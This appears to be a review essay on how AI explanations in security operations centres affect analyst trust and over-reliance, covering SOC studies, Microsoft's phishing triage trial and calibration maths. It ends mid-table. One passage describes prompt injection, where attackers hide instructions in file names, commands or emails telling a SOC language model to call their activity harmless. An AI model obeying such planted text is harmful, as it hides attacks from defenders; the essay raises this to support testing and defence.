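| Wrong conclusion from a true event | A real download becomes proof of malware | Not if the evidence already contains the conclusion |
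| Text written by the attacker | A malicious file has a name that suggests approved maintenance | No, because the name really is in the log |

To detect omissions, Phan and colleagues separately measure the share of the evidence that appears in the report. But if DeepXplain leaves the second machine out of its subgraph, the report could include all of the subgraph's evidence and still give the analyst no reason to extend the containment.

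*From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025) reports a case in which a language model investigating an intrusion wrongly concluded that a harmless program, ywm.exe, was malicious. It reached this conclusion because someone had downloaded the program from an outside address with certutil, a legitimate Windows tool that attackers often misuse. The download had happened, and the reasoning would persuade many analysts. An accurate citation to the log entry would have made the mistake look better supported.

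Evaluations can miss this problem if they examine only correct detections. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) scored language models' explanations from 1 to 5 against descriptions of the real attacks. Average scores ranged from 3.79 for classifying activity to 4.64 for explaining movement between machines. A language model gave the scores, and two of the researchers rated a sample of 30 to check them. All the explanations concerned activity that the models had correctly flagged, so the scores don't measure how convincing the explanations are when models wrongly flag a harmless program.

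Attackers can also put instructions to the language model in file names, commands or emails, such as telling it to describe their activity as harmless. This is called prompt injection. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing SOC language models for resistance to it, measuring how often they hallucinate, and running studies with people. Phan and colleagues report no test for prompt injection. DeepFaith's defender chooses its action before the language model writes anything, so an injected instruction couldn't prevent the isolation, but the resulting report might lead an analyst to reverse it.

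### Written explanations in front of seven analysts

In *PAIEL*, Kaneko, Okada and colleagues consulted working analysts. Their system explains single packets of network traffic from industrial equipment, such as the controls for a building's heating. Analysts find these packets hard to read because their meaning depends on long technical standards. PAIEL looks up the packet's command in a database built from the standard, retrieves related passages and gives both to a language model.

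The lookup can prevent plausible mistakes. One packet contained the entry "Record Data: 12". A language model without the standard wrongly described 12 as the length of the data in bytes, but PAIEL correctly identified it as the data itself.

In automatic tests, another language model judged whether the retrieved text supported each statement. PAIEL's average score was 0.876 for one industrial protocol and 0.695 for another, so about 30% of its statements about the second lacked support. One of the researchers also rated the explanations' accuracy, giving PAIEL 4.84 out of 5 and the language model alone 4.86. The extra material made the explanations more relevant but apparently no more accurate overall.

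Seven SOC analysts, both novices and veterans, then compared the two systems on their own traffic records, including security alerts. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement concerns | Language model alone | PAIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to use it | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Understanding the impact faster | 3.86 | 4.57 |
| Accuracy and reliability | 3.50 | 3.83 |
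| Ease of reading | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Telling normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

The analysts clearly preferred PAIEL and felt that it made them faster. But they rated it no better for helping them tell normal traffic from abnormal, which they would need to do when deciding whether to uphold or reverse a containment. The 0.14 difference in that rating amounts to one analyst giving one point less. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that explaining the protocol isn't enough for this task. They collected only opinions, so analysts who worked faster could also have been less accurate.

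### Microsoft's phishing triage agent

Microsoft sells an agent that acts on its own written verdicts. Employees report suspicious emails, and the agent decides whether each is malicious. It closes the alert if it judges the email harmless, and otherwise leaves the incident open for an analyst. Microsoft has since renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it, in preview, to some alerts about cloud systems and user accounts.

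According to Microsoft, a card on the incident page shows the verdict and the main evidence in ordinary language. The analyst can also open a record of the steps the agent took, or a diagram of its workflow. In the diagram, which Microsoft describes in a blog post, each phase is a card that expands to show more detail. An analyst who disagrees with the verdict can change the classification and explain why, and for email alerts the agent can apply that correction to similar cases later. A record of steps is easier to check than a paragraph, provided it is a log of what the agent did rather than another summary written afterwards. Microsoft presents the record as the logic behind the verdict but does not give any measurement of how faithful it is.

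The evidence on how people behave with the phishing triage agent is better than for any of the research systems above. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft trial in which 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group saw the agent's verdict and could open a text file with its reasons. A control group worked without the agent, and a third group received emails in the agent's order without knowing about it.

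The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono created errors. For a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and gave analysts the fluent reasons the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. He made sure that no detail in those reasons obviously contradicted the malicious email.

| Agent's verdict | Outcome measured | With the agent | Control group |
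|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Email judged malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | Email wrongly judged malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | Email judged harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | Email wrongly judged harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an email, analysts missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone, which is clear evidence of over-reliance. The same analysts were also much better at recognising harmless emails when the agent was right. They relied more on its "not malicious" verdicts whether those were right or wrong, and got no better at telling which were correct.

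Accepting these verdicts could still have been sensible. The analysts knew that "not malicious" verdicts were about 95% correct, and each queue had 19 that were correct and 1 that was wrong. On average, the agent's help would prevent about four false alarms per queue and cause 0.29 extra missed attacks. Relying on it is worthwhile unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm, as it may well be when a phishing email reaches someone who approves payments.

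Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the "malicious" verdicts uncritically, because their error rate on emails wrongly judged malicious was close to the control group's. But each analyst saw only one such email, and with just over 50 analysts in each of the two groups, the trial can't rule out a 20-percentage-point increase in the error rate. It also can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the verdict, because the same group received both and some analysts may never have opened the text file. The trial did not test the workflow diagram or include emails written to manipulate the agent.

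Microsoft advertises that the agent "identified 6.5X more malicious alerts". This figure from the trial refers to malicious alerts found per minute of analysts' time. It was calculated as if analysts had skipped every email the agent cleared and the agent had made no mistakes. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping those emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

In the product, too, the agent closes the alerts it considers harmless. Bono argues that reviewing them adds little because analysts mostly agree with the agent. However, the trial's analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. In the product, the explanation for such a mistake is in a closed alert, and the attack goes unnoticed unless the organisation checks a sample of closed alerts or the attacker sets off another alarm.

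## What analysts say they want: indicators, context and next steps

The explanations described so far mostly contain what researchers could calculate or what a vendor chose to display. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24 over three months about what they would like to see instead. Analysts wanted a short summary, the indicators behind an alert and a recommended next step, and they had little time for the model's inner workings while sorting alerts. These are stated preferences, so they don't establish which explanations would help analysts catch a mistaken containment action.

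### How the study worked

Rastogi and colleagues advertised the survey on security forums and professional networking sites, and asked early respondents to pass it on. They acknowledge that this favours well-connected people. All participants had at least a year of hands-on SOC experience and were actively sorting alerts or investigating incidents. The interviewees had a median of four years in the job. Nine were tier 1 analysts, eleven were tier 2 analysts and four were threat hunters or senior analysts (tier 3), so the findings about tier 3 rest on very few people.

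The survey took 15 to 20 minutes. Its questions covered what respondents do first when an alert arrives, how long they take to resolve it, and what frustrates them about tools that don't show their reasoning. It also included screenshots of two dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines, and asked which formats seemed most actionable or trustworthy.

In the interviews, Rastogi and colleagues asked how people validate alerts, what information they lack, and which kinds of explanation would raise their confidence. Some interviewees also judged the clarity, usefulness and credibility of sample explanations that an OpenAI language model wrote for realistic alerts, such as a suspicious link in an email. The study recorded participants' preferences but not their mistakes, because neither part required them to decide whether an alert was genuine and then find out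 if they were right.

### What the analysts asked for

One interviewee would look at where a suspicious email came from and then at the immediate actions, because "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". Analysts still wanted a reason, as long as it was quick to read. Another interviewee said seeing a known malicious domain made them considerably more confident.

A confidence score alone wasn't enough. One senior interviewee, faced with a 92% score on a phishing alert, wanted to know how the system had reached that number, including which log entries or past incidents supported it. Another complained that a popular detection platform lacks "the organizational perspective", which would include the value of the machine, the user's job and what is normal for both. Asking for this context is sensible even if the scores are calibrated, because a 92% score could be accurate across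 all of a vendor's customers but far too high for a company that does business with the flagged domain every week.

Interviewees rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions or the prediction uncertainty field during live work. This is a poor reason to remove either, because what analysts read first does not reliably show what they would need in the rare case where the system is wrong. The uncertainty field may be the only warning that a verdict is shaky, but analysts hurrying to close an alert have little reason to look for one.

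Analysts also wanted help connecting alerts. When several severe alerts arrive together, analysts have to work out whether they belong to the same attack, and interviewees said their tools seldom do this. The interviewees liked the idea of a timeline that links, for example, a phishing email to a later attempt to gain administrator access.

Several people with more than three years' experience found step-by-step guidance less relevant, although they thought it would help newcomers. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes similar variety in a working SOC, where researchers handled queued alerts alongside the analysts and built an AI assistant for them. The assistant gathers evidence and leaves the decision to the analyst. The researchers saw that analysts differed in the detail they preferred, how they structured reports and how they investigated, so a person's tier may not predict what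 they want to read.

Rastogi and colleagues support their findings with quotations and don't count how many participants held each view, so the 248 survey responses are weaker evidence than a sample of that size could provide.

In the interviews, "next step" usually meant a response, such as isolating a device. Once the software has isolated the device, the most useful next step is a check that could prove the software wrong, such as phoning the device's owner.

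### The VPN example

Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the needs of the three tiers with a short log from a VPN, a service that lets employees connect to the office network from elsewhere. At 14:05:31 and 14:05:45, someone fails to log in as jsmith. At 14:06:15, a login from the same outside address succeeds. Forty-five seconds later, 10 MB of data starts moving from that address to an internal machine, and at 14:08:10 a sensor raises an alert about a suspected large transfer of 50 MB between the same two points.

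They read the log as possible credential theft, with a risk that the attacker is taking data out, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. VPN users connect from outside the office, so an outside address is suspicious only if it is unusual for jsmith. Many people mistype a password twice. The transfers also run inwards, whereas stolen data would normally travel out. An attacker may have been uploading tools, or jsmith may have been uploading a presentation. If the explanation warned of data theft, the analyst might search for missing files when it is more urgent to find the uploaded ones.

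Suppose the defence software disabled jsmith's account and ended the VPN session at 14:08:30. The explanations below follow the division of work that Rastogi and colleagues propose, with invented details where the log has none.

| Analyst | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The software disabled jsmith's account and ended its VPN session at 14:08:30. Two failed logins and a successful one came from an address jsmith has never used, and 10 MB and 50 MB transfers to an internal machine followed. Call jsmith on the number in the staff directory. If jsmith made the login, restore the account. Otherwise keep it disabled and pass the case to tier 2. |
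| Tier 2 | The outside address tried no other accounts and appears in no threat report. In the past 90 days jsmith has sent no files to this machine, which is still online. Disabling the account did not remove the new files. Find out what they are and whether anyone has opened them, then decide whether to isolate the machine. |
| Tier 3 | A rule that combines failed logins, a success and a large transfer triggered the action. From a familiar address, the same events would have left the account active. In the past year the rule acted 40 times, and in 31 cases the user was an employee on a trip. The traffic records give the size and direction of a transfer but not its contents. Look for the same pattern on other accounts, and test whether the rule should require a further sign. |

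The most useful fact for a tier 1 analyst deciding whether to restore the account is in the tier 3 row. If 31 of the rule's 40 earlier actions affected innocent travellers, the account is probably jsmith's and the phone call is urgent. Rastogi and colleagues assign the system's behaviour over time to tier 3, along with uncertainty estimates and model internals. But a track record fits on one line and is much easier to understand than a model's weights.

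### When a list of indicators is enough

An explanation based on indicators works well if each indicator has few innocent causes and the analyst can check it in seconds. A file hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, usually meets both conditions when it matches known malware, but other indicators need more support.

| Case | What the list contains | Possible innocent cause | What else the analyst needs |
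|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware | A matching file hash | A security team's test sample | Whether the file ran |
| Listed address | A connection to a known malicious address | The address has a new owner, or several services share it | Who listed it, and when |
| Stolen password | A successful login, perhaps from a new place | Travel or a new phone | The user's confirmation, and what the account did next |
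| Legitimate tool | A remote-access program or mshta.exe | An administrator at work | Who or what started the program, and for what purpose |
| New malware | Possibly nothing | None | The program's behaviour |

An attacker's login with a stolen password looks like the employee's in most respects. More indicators of the same sort don't help much, because the login time, the account name and the successful password check could all come from either person. The analyst needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as jsmith's answer when asked about the login by phone.

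Legitimate tools also cause the opposite error. An analyst who knows that attackers misuse mshta.exe may treat its name as proof of an attack, while one who sees administrators run it every week may dismiss it. A list of indicators for the healthcare intrusion that Kelly described would contain little that looks malicious. A short list can therefore lead an analyst to undo a correct containment.

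### CORTEX

Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, a design that would adjust each explanation to its reader. One module stores the analyst's tier and permissions. Another gathers context from past incidents and outside threat reports. A generator then writes an explanation in layers. A feedback module records which panels the analyst opens so that it can change what appears first next time. Urgent alerts get the shortest explanations.

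In their phishing example, the first view shows the label "Spearphishing", a threat score of 91 out of 100, a known malicious sender domain and the instruction to isolate the device. The second view, for tier 2 analysts, adds that the user opened the email at 08:34, that a macro (a small program inside a document) ran at 08:35, and that the device belongs to the finance team's leader. The third view shows feature attributions and the model's history.

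The layers keep the first view short, as the interviewees wanted, but the tier 1 analyst sees the instruction to isolate the device without seeing the macro, which is the main reason for it. If the user had never opened the attachment, deleting the email might have been enough. The analyst would also need to escalate the case to learn whose work the isolation will interrupt.

The feedback module could make this worse. An analyst who trusts the system too much will stop opening the evidence panel, and CORTEX would learn to make the panel less prominent. It would be safer to always show the strongest evidence for and against the action.

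Another example, from CORTEX, shows how the narratives that analysts asked for can go wrong. The log has three entries from one computer: a failed login as "admin", a successful switch from that account to full administrator rights, and an outgoing connection. The sample narrative describes "initial brute-force access", followed by the gain in rights and potential data theft. But the log contains one failed attempt and no successful login, so it doesn't establish how anyone got in. The narrative also links these events to an ATT&CK entry for the Windows command shell, although the log comes from a Linux or similar system. A busy reader would probably accept the story because it fills in the missing step.

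In the paper's pilot, analysts sorted ten alerts with basic explanations or with CORTEX. With CORTEX, average time per alert fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, and self-rated mental workload fell by 18%. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% with the basic version. Rastogi and colleagues don't report how many analysts took part or how many alerts they judged correctly. Matching the model's confidence is also the wrong target, because an analyst who does so perfectly will trust the model most when it is most confident, even if it is wrong.

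### The trust-explainability curve

Rastogi and colleagues argue that trust rises as an explanation gets more detailed, then falls once the detail becomes confusing. They call this the trust-explainability curve. It sounds plausible, and some interviewees said that long or obscure justifications might make them doubt a system or ignore its explanation.

The researchers based the curve on interviews rather than measured decisions. They split the interviews into short statements and coded each for the trust it expressed and the complexity of the explanation it concerned. They then averaged the trust scores at each level of complexity and drew a conceptual curve through the averages.

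An appendix lists 20 of these statements, from ten analysts, with trust scores out of 10. Average trust rises with complexity, from 4.8 for low (four statements) to 6.5 for medium (ten) and 8.3 for high (six). The decline may be in the rows that Rastogi and colleagues omitted to save space, but their drawing labels that part "Overload zone?", with a question mark.

The coding is also hard to interpret. The high-complexity group includes one statement praising immediate action steps because they "reduce panic" and another praising clear indicators. Analysts said they wanted both of these simple elements during triage, so the high scores may reflect useful content more than extensive detail.

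Even a well-measured curve would plot trust, so designers who aimed for its peak would make analysts as trusting as possible. But when the software has isolated a healthy laptop, the best explanation lowers the analyst's trust in that decision.

### Accepting a less accurate system

According to the paper's abstract, participants were consistently willing to accept explained outputs even when the system was less accurate, as long as the explanation seemed relevant and was backed by evidence. The closest support among the six findings is a remark by one analyst, who said that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which cases those were.

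Whether this attitude is reasonable depends on how many errors the explanation helps the analyst catch. Imagine a system that is right in 95 of 100 containments but gives no reasons, so the analyst upholds them all and 5 errors remain. A second system is right in only 90 but lists its evidence. If the evidence leads the analyst to reverse 7 of the 10 wrong containments and one correct one, leaving 4 errors in total, the less accurate system is the better choice. If the analyst catches only 2 of the wrong ones and still reverses a correct one, the total is 9, and preferring that system because it explains itself is a form of over-reliance. Rastogi and colleagues' main study has no data that could distinguish the two situations.

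Learning from experience also requires feedback. An employee whose laptop is cut off will usually complain, but an unused service account could stay disabled for months without anyone discovering the mistake, so the analyst would remember disabling it as a success.

### How much autonomy experts would allow

Managers often decide whether software may act alone, and their wishes differ from those of analysts with a queue to clear. Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations for *Navigating Autonomy* (2024). Sixteen were chief information security officers, and the group averaged 15 years in the field. The researchers showed the experts a five-level scale and asked which level would suit each of their tasks.

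| Level | Tasks that experts placed there |
|---|---|
| 1. Software supports the decision | Summaries for risk management, draft policies |
| 2. Software acts after human approval | Responses to major incidents, including patching and isolation |
| 3. Software acts unless a human vetoes it | Most tasks with far-reaching or hard-to-reverse effects |
| 4. Software acts, then informs | Automated penetration tests, firewall configuration |
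| 5. Software acts without informing | Continuous monitoring, distributing user privileges |

Experts seemed to have trouble understanding or applying level 3, the veto that Mohsin and colleagues' scale omits. They also put isolation at level 2, which seems to count against products like Defender. But they would allow more autonomy when an attack was urgent and the action reversible, and less when a mistake could shut down the whole company. One pointed out that ransomware can break out less than an hour after the first infection. By this reasoning, isolating a single laptop could belong at level 4 because it is urgent and easy to undo, while isolating a central server would still need approval.

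Transparency shaped the experts' trust, as did their own experience of AI and the ability to oversee it. They wanted to know which factors had produced a result, how the model worked, what data had trained it and what infrastructure it ran on. Rastogi and colleagues' analysts mostly skipped the last three. The two groups have different jobs. A manager has to justify the system to executives and legal authorities before and after an incident, whereas a tier 1 analyst has to decide about one account.

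One expert's principle was "never trust, and verify". Roch and colleagues warn that checking every action would remove much of the benefit of automation, and conclude that experts need to trust AI enough to stop verifying everything. That trust is sensible only where the system has earned it. Many of the experts they interviewed had not yet used the tools under discussion for most of their work, and seven of the 27 said they did not trust AI.

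### Scepticism and the need to justify a decision

Analysts may also want explanations to protect themselves if a decision is questioned. *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, an article from the University at Buffalo School of Management, summarises 32 interviews by Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral student there. An AI wrote the article and university staff edited it, so its details call for some caution. Singh found that professionals consider both whether the system is right and whether a decision would withstand scrutiny from regulators, lawyers or auditors. He also describes an "explanation load", in which analysts receive fewer alerts but each comes with dense evidence that takes effort to assess.

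Some organisations require formal documentation when someone overrides the AI. This may discourage careless reversals, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than disagreeing. The experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that this will leave more errors uncorrected. If Omar has to write a page to release the accountant's laptop, while Ruth can keep it isolated with a click, the procedure encourages over-reliance however good the explanation is. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove the difference in effort.

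Singh's interviewees said their confidence rose after visible successes and fell after errors or well-known failures. Boughton and Reid (2025) surveyed 58 cybersecurity experts and found apprehension about algorithmic bias and uncertainty about AI's long-term effect on jobs. These concerns are broader, and a clearer explanation of one containment action is unlikely to settle either.

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* goes beyond interviews by observing people as they used an AI tool to sort alerts in a simulated SOC. The wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts both influenced whether participants relied on the tool too much or remained sceptical. The paper also describes how early failures can leave people distrustful even after a system has improved. An analyst with that history might reverse correct containments for months. If wording alone can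 change behaviour, two differently worded explanations of the VPN case, with identical indicators, could lead one analyst to restore jsmith's account and another to leave it disabled.

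## Four explanation formats compared on an alert dashboard

Researchers can learn which explanations analysts want by interviewing them, but they need alerts with known answers to test whether those explanations help. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) used such alerts to compare four explanation formats. Participants classified the most alerts correctly when they had a confidence score that they could expand into a written reason. But the experiment can't show whether this format helped them catch the system's mistakes, partly because the paper doesn't report how often the system was wrong.

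### The dashboard

Rajhans recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. On a prototype dashboard, each person classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each format, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Each alert came with its time, the addresses involved, related events, a risk score for the machine, the matching ATT&CK techniques and a recommendation from an AI assistant. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand. Rajhans varied the order of the formats so that practice and tiredness wouldn't favour any one format.

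| Format | What appeared on screen | What participants could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | Probability bars, shading and colour gradients, without "high" or "low" labels | Hover to see how the score would shift if the data changed |
| Written reason | Two or three sentences from a language model, giving an observation, the reasoning and a conclusion | Read it |
| Counterfactual | A condition, such as that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address were not on a threat list | Expand the panel and, for some alerts, move sliders to change the data |
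| Hybrid | A confidence bar | Open a written reason underneath |

An analyst can see from a counterfactual which fact to check, such as the entry on the threat list. But some decisions have no simple counterfactual. Suppose the accountant's laptop renamed 400 files and ran a command that deletes backups, and the system would have isolated it for either action alone. No single change would have kept the laptop online, so a panel that tests one change at a time would have no counterfactual to show.

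The assistant in the experiment followed a fixed template of rules, which makes counterfactuals fairly easy to produce. A product such as Defender, whose verdicts come from many models, would have to rerun those models on altered data to produce them.

### What participants did

| Measure | Confidence display | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
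| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| First judgement changed | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The workload figure comes from a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Counterfactuals felt the most demanding, and participants spent an average of 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting them, about a third of their time. The hybrid was quicker and felt less demanding than counterfactuals, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The hybrid therefore looks like the most practical of the four formats for a busy SOC.

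Written reasons were the fastest to use. Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically, but gives no figures. The paper's guidelines still recommend written reasons as the main format for junior analysts, with a counterfactual as the next step. If Rajhans is right about novices, junior analysts may need the counterfactual first.

The sample is small. With 24 people and four alerts per format, each percentage is based on 96 decisions. The hybrid's 17-point lead over the confidence display therefore amounts to about 17 more correct answers. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that lead would be about 5 to 29 points. The interval for the hybrid's 11-point lead over written reasons would be about −1 to 23, so that lead could be due to chance.

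Rajhans's own test gives a much more decisive result, F(3, 69) = 18.42. F compares the variation between formats with the variation left over in individual scores, and a value this high implies only about 9 percentage points of leftover variation. The score of someone who usually gets three-quarters of alerts right would normally vary by about 22 points over four alerts through luck alone. With that much variation, F would be about 3, barely enough for significance. Perhaps the participants answered unusually alike, or Rajhans scored accuracy in a way the paper doesn't describe.

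Participants also decided within about 20 seconds, whereas analysts in the CORTEX pilot took more than three minutes per alert, so the experiment's results apply better to sorting alerts quickly than to reviewing a containment action.

### Two readings of the same results

Rajhans did not include a condition without explanations. The dashboard recorded when participants changed their minds after reading an explanation, so the accuracy of their first judgements could have served as a baseline, but the paper doesn't report that accuracy.

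The share of changed judgements limits how much each format could have helped or harmed. For example, 12% of judgements changed with the confidence display, so it can't have raised or lowered accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. If first judgements were equally accurate in all four formats, between 59% and 77% of them must have been correct. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at each end of that range.

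| First judgements correct | Confidence display | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | +6 | +12 | +19 | +23 |
| 77% | −12 | −6 | +1 | +5 |

The published results fit both 59% and 77%. At 59%, every format helps, but at 77%, the confidence display and the written reasons make people worse at the task, and the hybrid is barely better than no explanation.

Rajhans also does not report the assistant's accuracy. If its recommendations were right 90% of the time, someone who accepted all of them would have done better than the hybrid group. Without knowing which recommendations were wrong, nobody can calculate over-reliance or under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis's review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind, and Rajhans's behavioural measures have the same limitation. A new explanation format could easily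 do harm. Of the experiments the review included, seven reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse, and six reported no explicit effect.

Rajhans is a software engineering manager at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and so has a professional interest in finding that interface design matters. But the paper calls its guidelines preliminary and recommends larger studies in working SOCs. Its assistant only gave advice, so no participant had to decide whether to reconnect a machine the software had already isolated.

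### Why the trust score is not calibration

The trust score is the result of a questionnaire about trust in automation, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, though Rajhans calls it "trust calibration". Rajhans attributes the questionnaire to "Schaffer & Barlow" but does not list it among the references. Such questionnaires are common in research, and people typically rate how far they agree with statements such as "The AI is reliable". McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) examine the validity of an established one in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*.

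Suppose participants rated their trust after every recommendation, and three out of four recommendations were correct. The average of their ratings couldn't show whether their trust matched the system's reliability.

| | Trust after a correct recommendation | Trust after a wrong one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 80 | 78 | 79.5 |
| Format B | 75 | 30 | 63.8 |

Format A has the highest average score, but its users trust wrong recommendations almost as much as correct ones. Format B's users come much closer to appropriate trust. Under Rajhans's guidelines, designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust, but the average score doesn't measure the difference between them.

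Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, used a better test by measuring whether people trust a good system more than a poor one. They asked 196 people recruited online to rate two programs that recognise handwritten digits. One scored 99% in one test but only 80% in another, which suggested that it had memorised its examples. The other program scored 95% and 90%, and participants rightly trusted it more. However, the study still measured trust in a whole system, and an analyst needs to know when a generally good system has made a mistake.

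Trust is an imperfect guide to reliance even when measured well, and the measurement may be biased. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues investigated whether a popular trust questionnaire has this bias.

### What a confidence display needs

In symbols, calibrated scores (those that match observed frequencies) satisfy

P(decision is correct | score = c) = c

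for every score c. A SOC can check this by grouping past containments by score and comparing each group's average score with the share that proved correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the differences:

ECE = Σ (nᵦ ÷ n) × |share correct in group b − average score in group b|

where nᵦ is the number of cases in group b and n is the total. Suppose 60 containments have a score of 95% and 54 of them are correct (90%), while another 40 have a score of 70% and 30 are correct (75%). Both groups are off by 5 points, so the ECE is 5 points. The software is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second.

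Confidence scores need to be calibrated, and they also need to be lower for containments that are more likely to be wrong. Software that is right 99% of the time could display 99% on every containment and be perfectly calibrated, but analysts couldn't use the score to decide which containments to doubt. Rajhans doesn't report whether the scores in the experiment had either property, so the confidence display may have performed poorly because of bad scores rather than a bad format.

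People are poor at noticing miscalibration on their own. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. As a whole, this group followed the AI's advice more often than the group with the calibrated AI, and its rate of misuse (accepting wrong advice) was 41%, compared with 28%. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the increase in over-reliance.

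In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration. People misused the overconfident AI less but also rejected more of its correct advice, so overall results did not improve. Warning users that a system tends to be overconfident is therefore a weak substitute for correcting its confidence scores.

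Practice with feedback works better, at least in a simple task. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only its confidence score, and told them the answer after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the correct ones.

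Li and Steyvers model this learning with the equation

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

where c is the displayed confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right. The number b represents general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the person responds to changes in its score. Participants started with b at about 0.6, so they took a score of 50% to mean about 65%. After each trial they adjusted b and w in proportion to their error.

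Analysts would learn far more slowly than the experiment's participants. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so each participant saw about 25 mistakes in roughly nine minutes. An analyst reviewing a system with 99% precision would need about 2,500 containments to see that many, and might never find out that some of them were mistakes. In a SOC, the vendor or the security team therefore has to do most of the calibration.

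A good score may also need an explanation beside it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This gives some support to Rajhans's hybrid, if its written reason cites evidence the analyst can check.

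### Turning a probability into a decision

Even with a calibrated 60%, an analyst needs to know how much harm each mistake would do before deciding whether to isolate a machine. Let p be the probability of a real attack. As in the comparison of Ruth and Omar, W is the harm from a wrong containment and M the harm from leaving an attacker in control.

If the software isolates the machine, it does harm W only when there is no attack, so the expected harm is (1 − p)W. If it leaves the machine online, the expected harm is pM. Containment is the better choice when

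(1 − p)W < pM

which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + M)

The earlier threshold for escalating alerts has the same form. With invented figures, the rule for containment works out as follows for two machines.

| | Accountant's laptop | Hospital's drug-order server |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a wrong containment (W) | £500 | £300,000 |
| Harm from a missed attack (M) | £9,500 | £100,000 |
| Threshold | 5% | 75% |
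| Best choice at 60% | Isolate | Leave online and investigate |

M covers only the harm an attacker could do before an analyst checks the machine in some other way, so it can be smaller than W even if the attack would eventually be disastrous.

Miscalibration matters when it moves a case across the threshold. Suppose the software displays 90% when the true probability is 70%. This makes no difference for the laptop, because both figures are far above its 5% threshold. For the server, the displayed figure favours isolation, which has an expected harm of £90,000, even though leaving the server online has an expected harm of £70,000.

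When the software has already acted, the analyst should count only the harm still to come. If the accountant's laptop goes offline at two in the morning, a wrong isolation might cost £50 before work starts, so isolation is justified if the probability of an attack is above about 0.5%. At nine o'clock the accountant needs the laptop, and that threshold rises to 5%. If the probability of an attack is 2%, the software was right to isolate the laptop overnight, and the analyst is right to release it in the morning even if the evidence hasn't changed.

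The rule also assumes that containment stops all the harm. If containment prevents only a share e, the threshold becomes W ÷ (W + eM). With e at one half, the threshold rises to about 10% for the laptop and 86% for the server. When Defender contained one account while the attacker used several, e would have been well below 1.

With a threshold as low as 5%, the software could isolate up to 19 healthy laptops for every compromised one. A few such mistakes might cost £500 each, but hundreds in one day would overwhelm the help desk and the analysts who review them. That would make W much higher, which would raise the threshold.

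### A simulation of cost-based confidence signals

Chowdhury and Tanvir built this kind of threshold into a display for sorting alerts. They tested it on records from UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, with two detection models, logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a random forest (which combines many decision trees).

The study compared three displays, each with a fixed rule for when a simulated analyst would escalate an alert. With only a label, the analyst escalates alerts scored at 50% or more. With raw confidence scores, the threshold rises to 70%. The third display shows calibrated scores, a marker of uncertainty and a recommendation to escalate at 9% or more, the threshold for the study's ten-to-one cost ratio.

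| Model and display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
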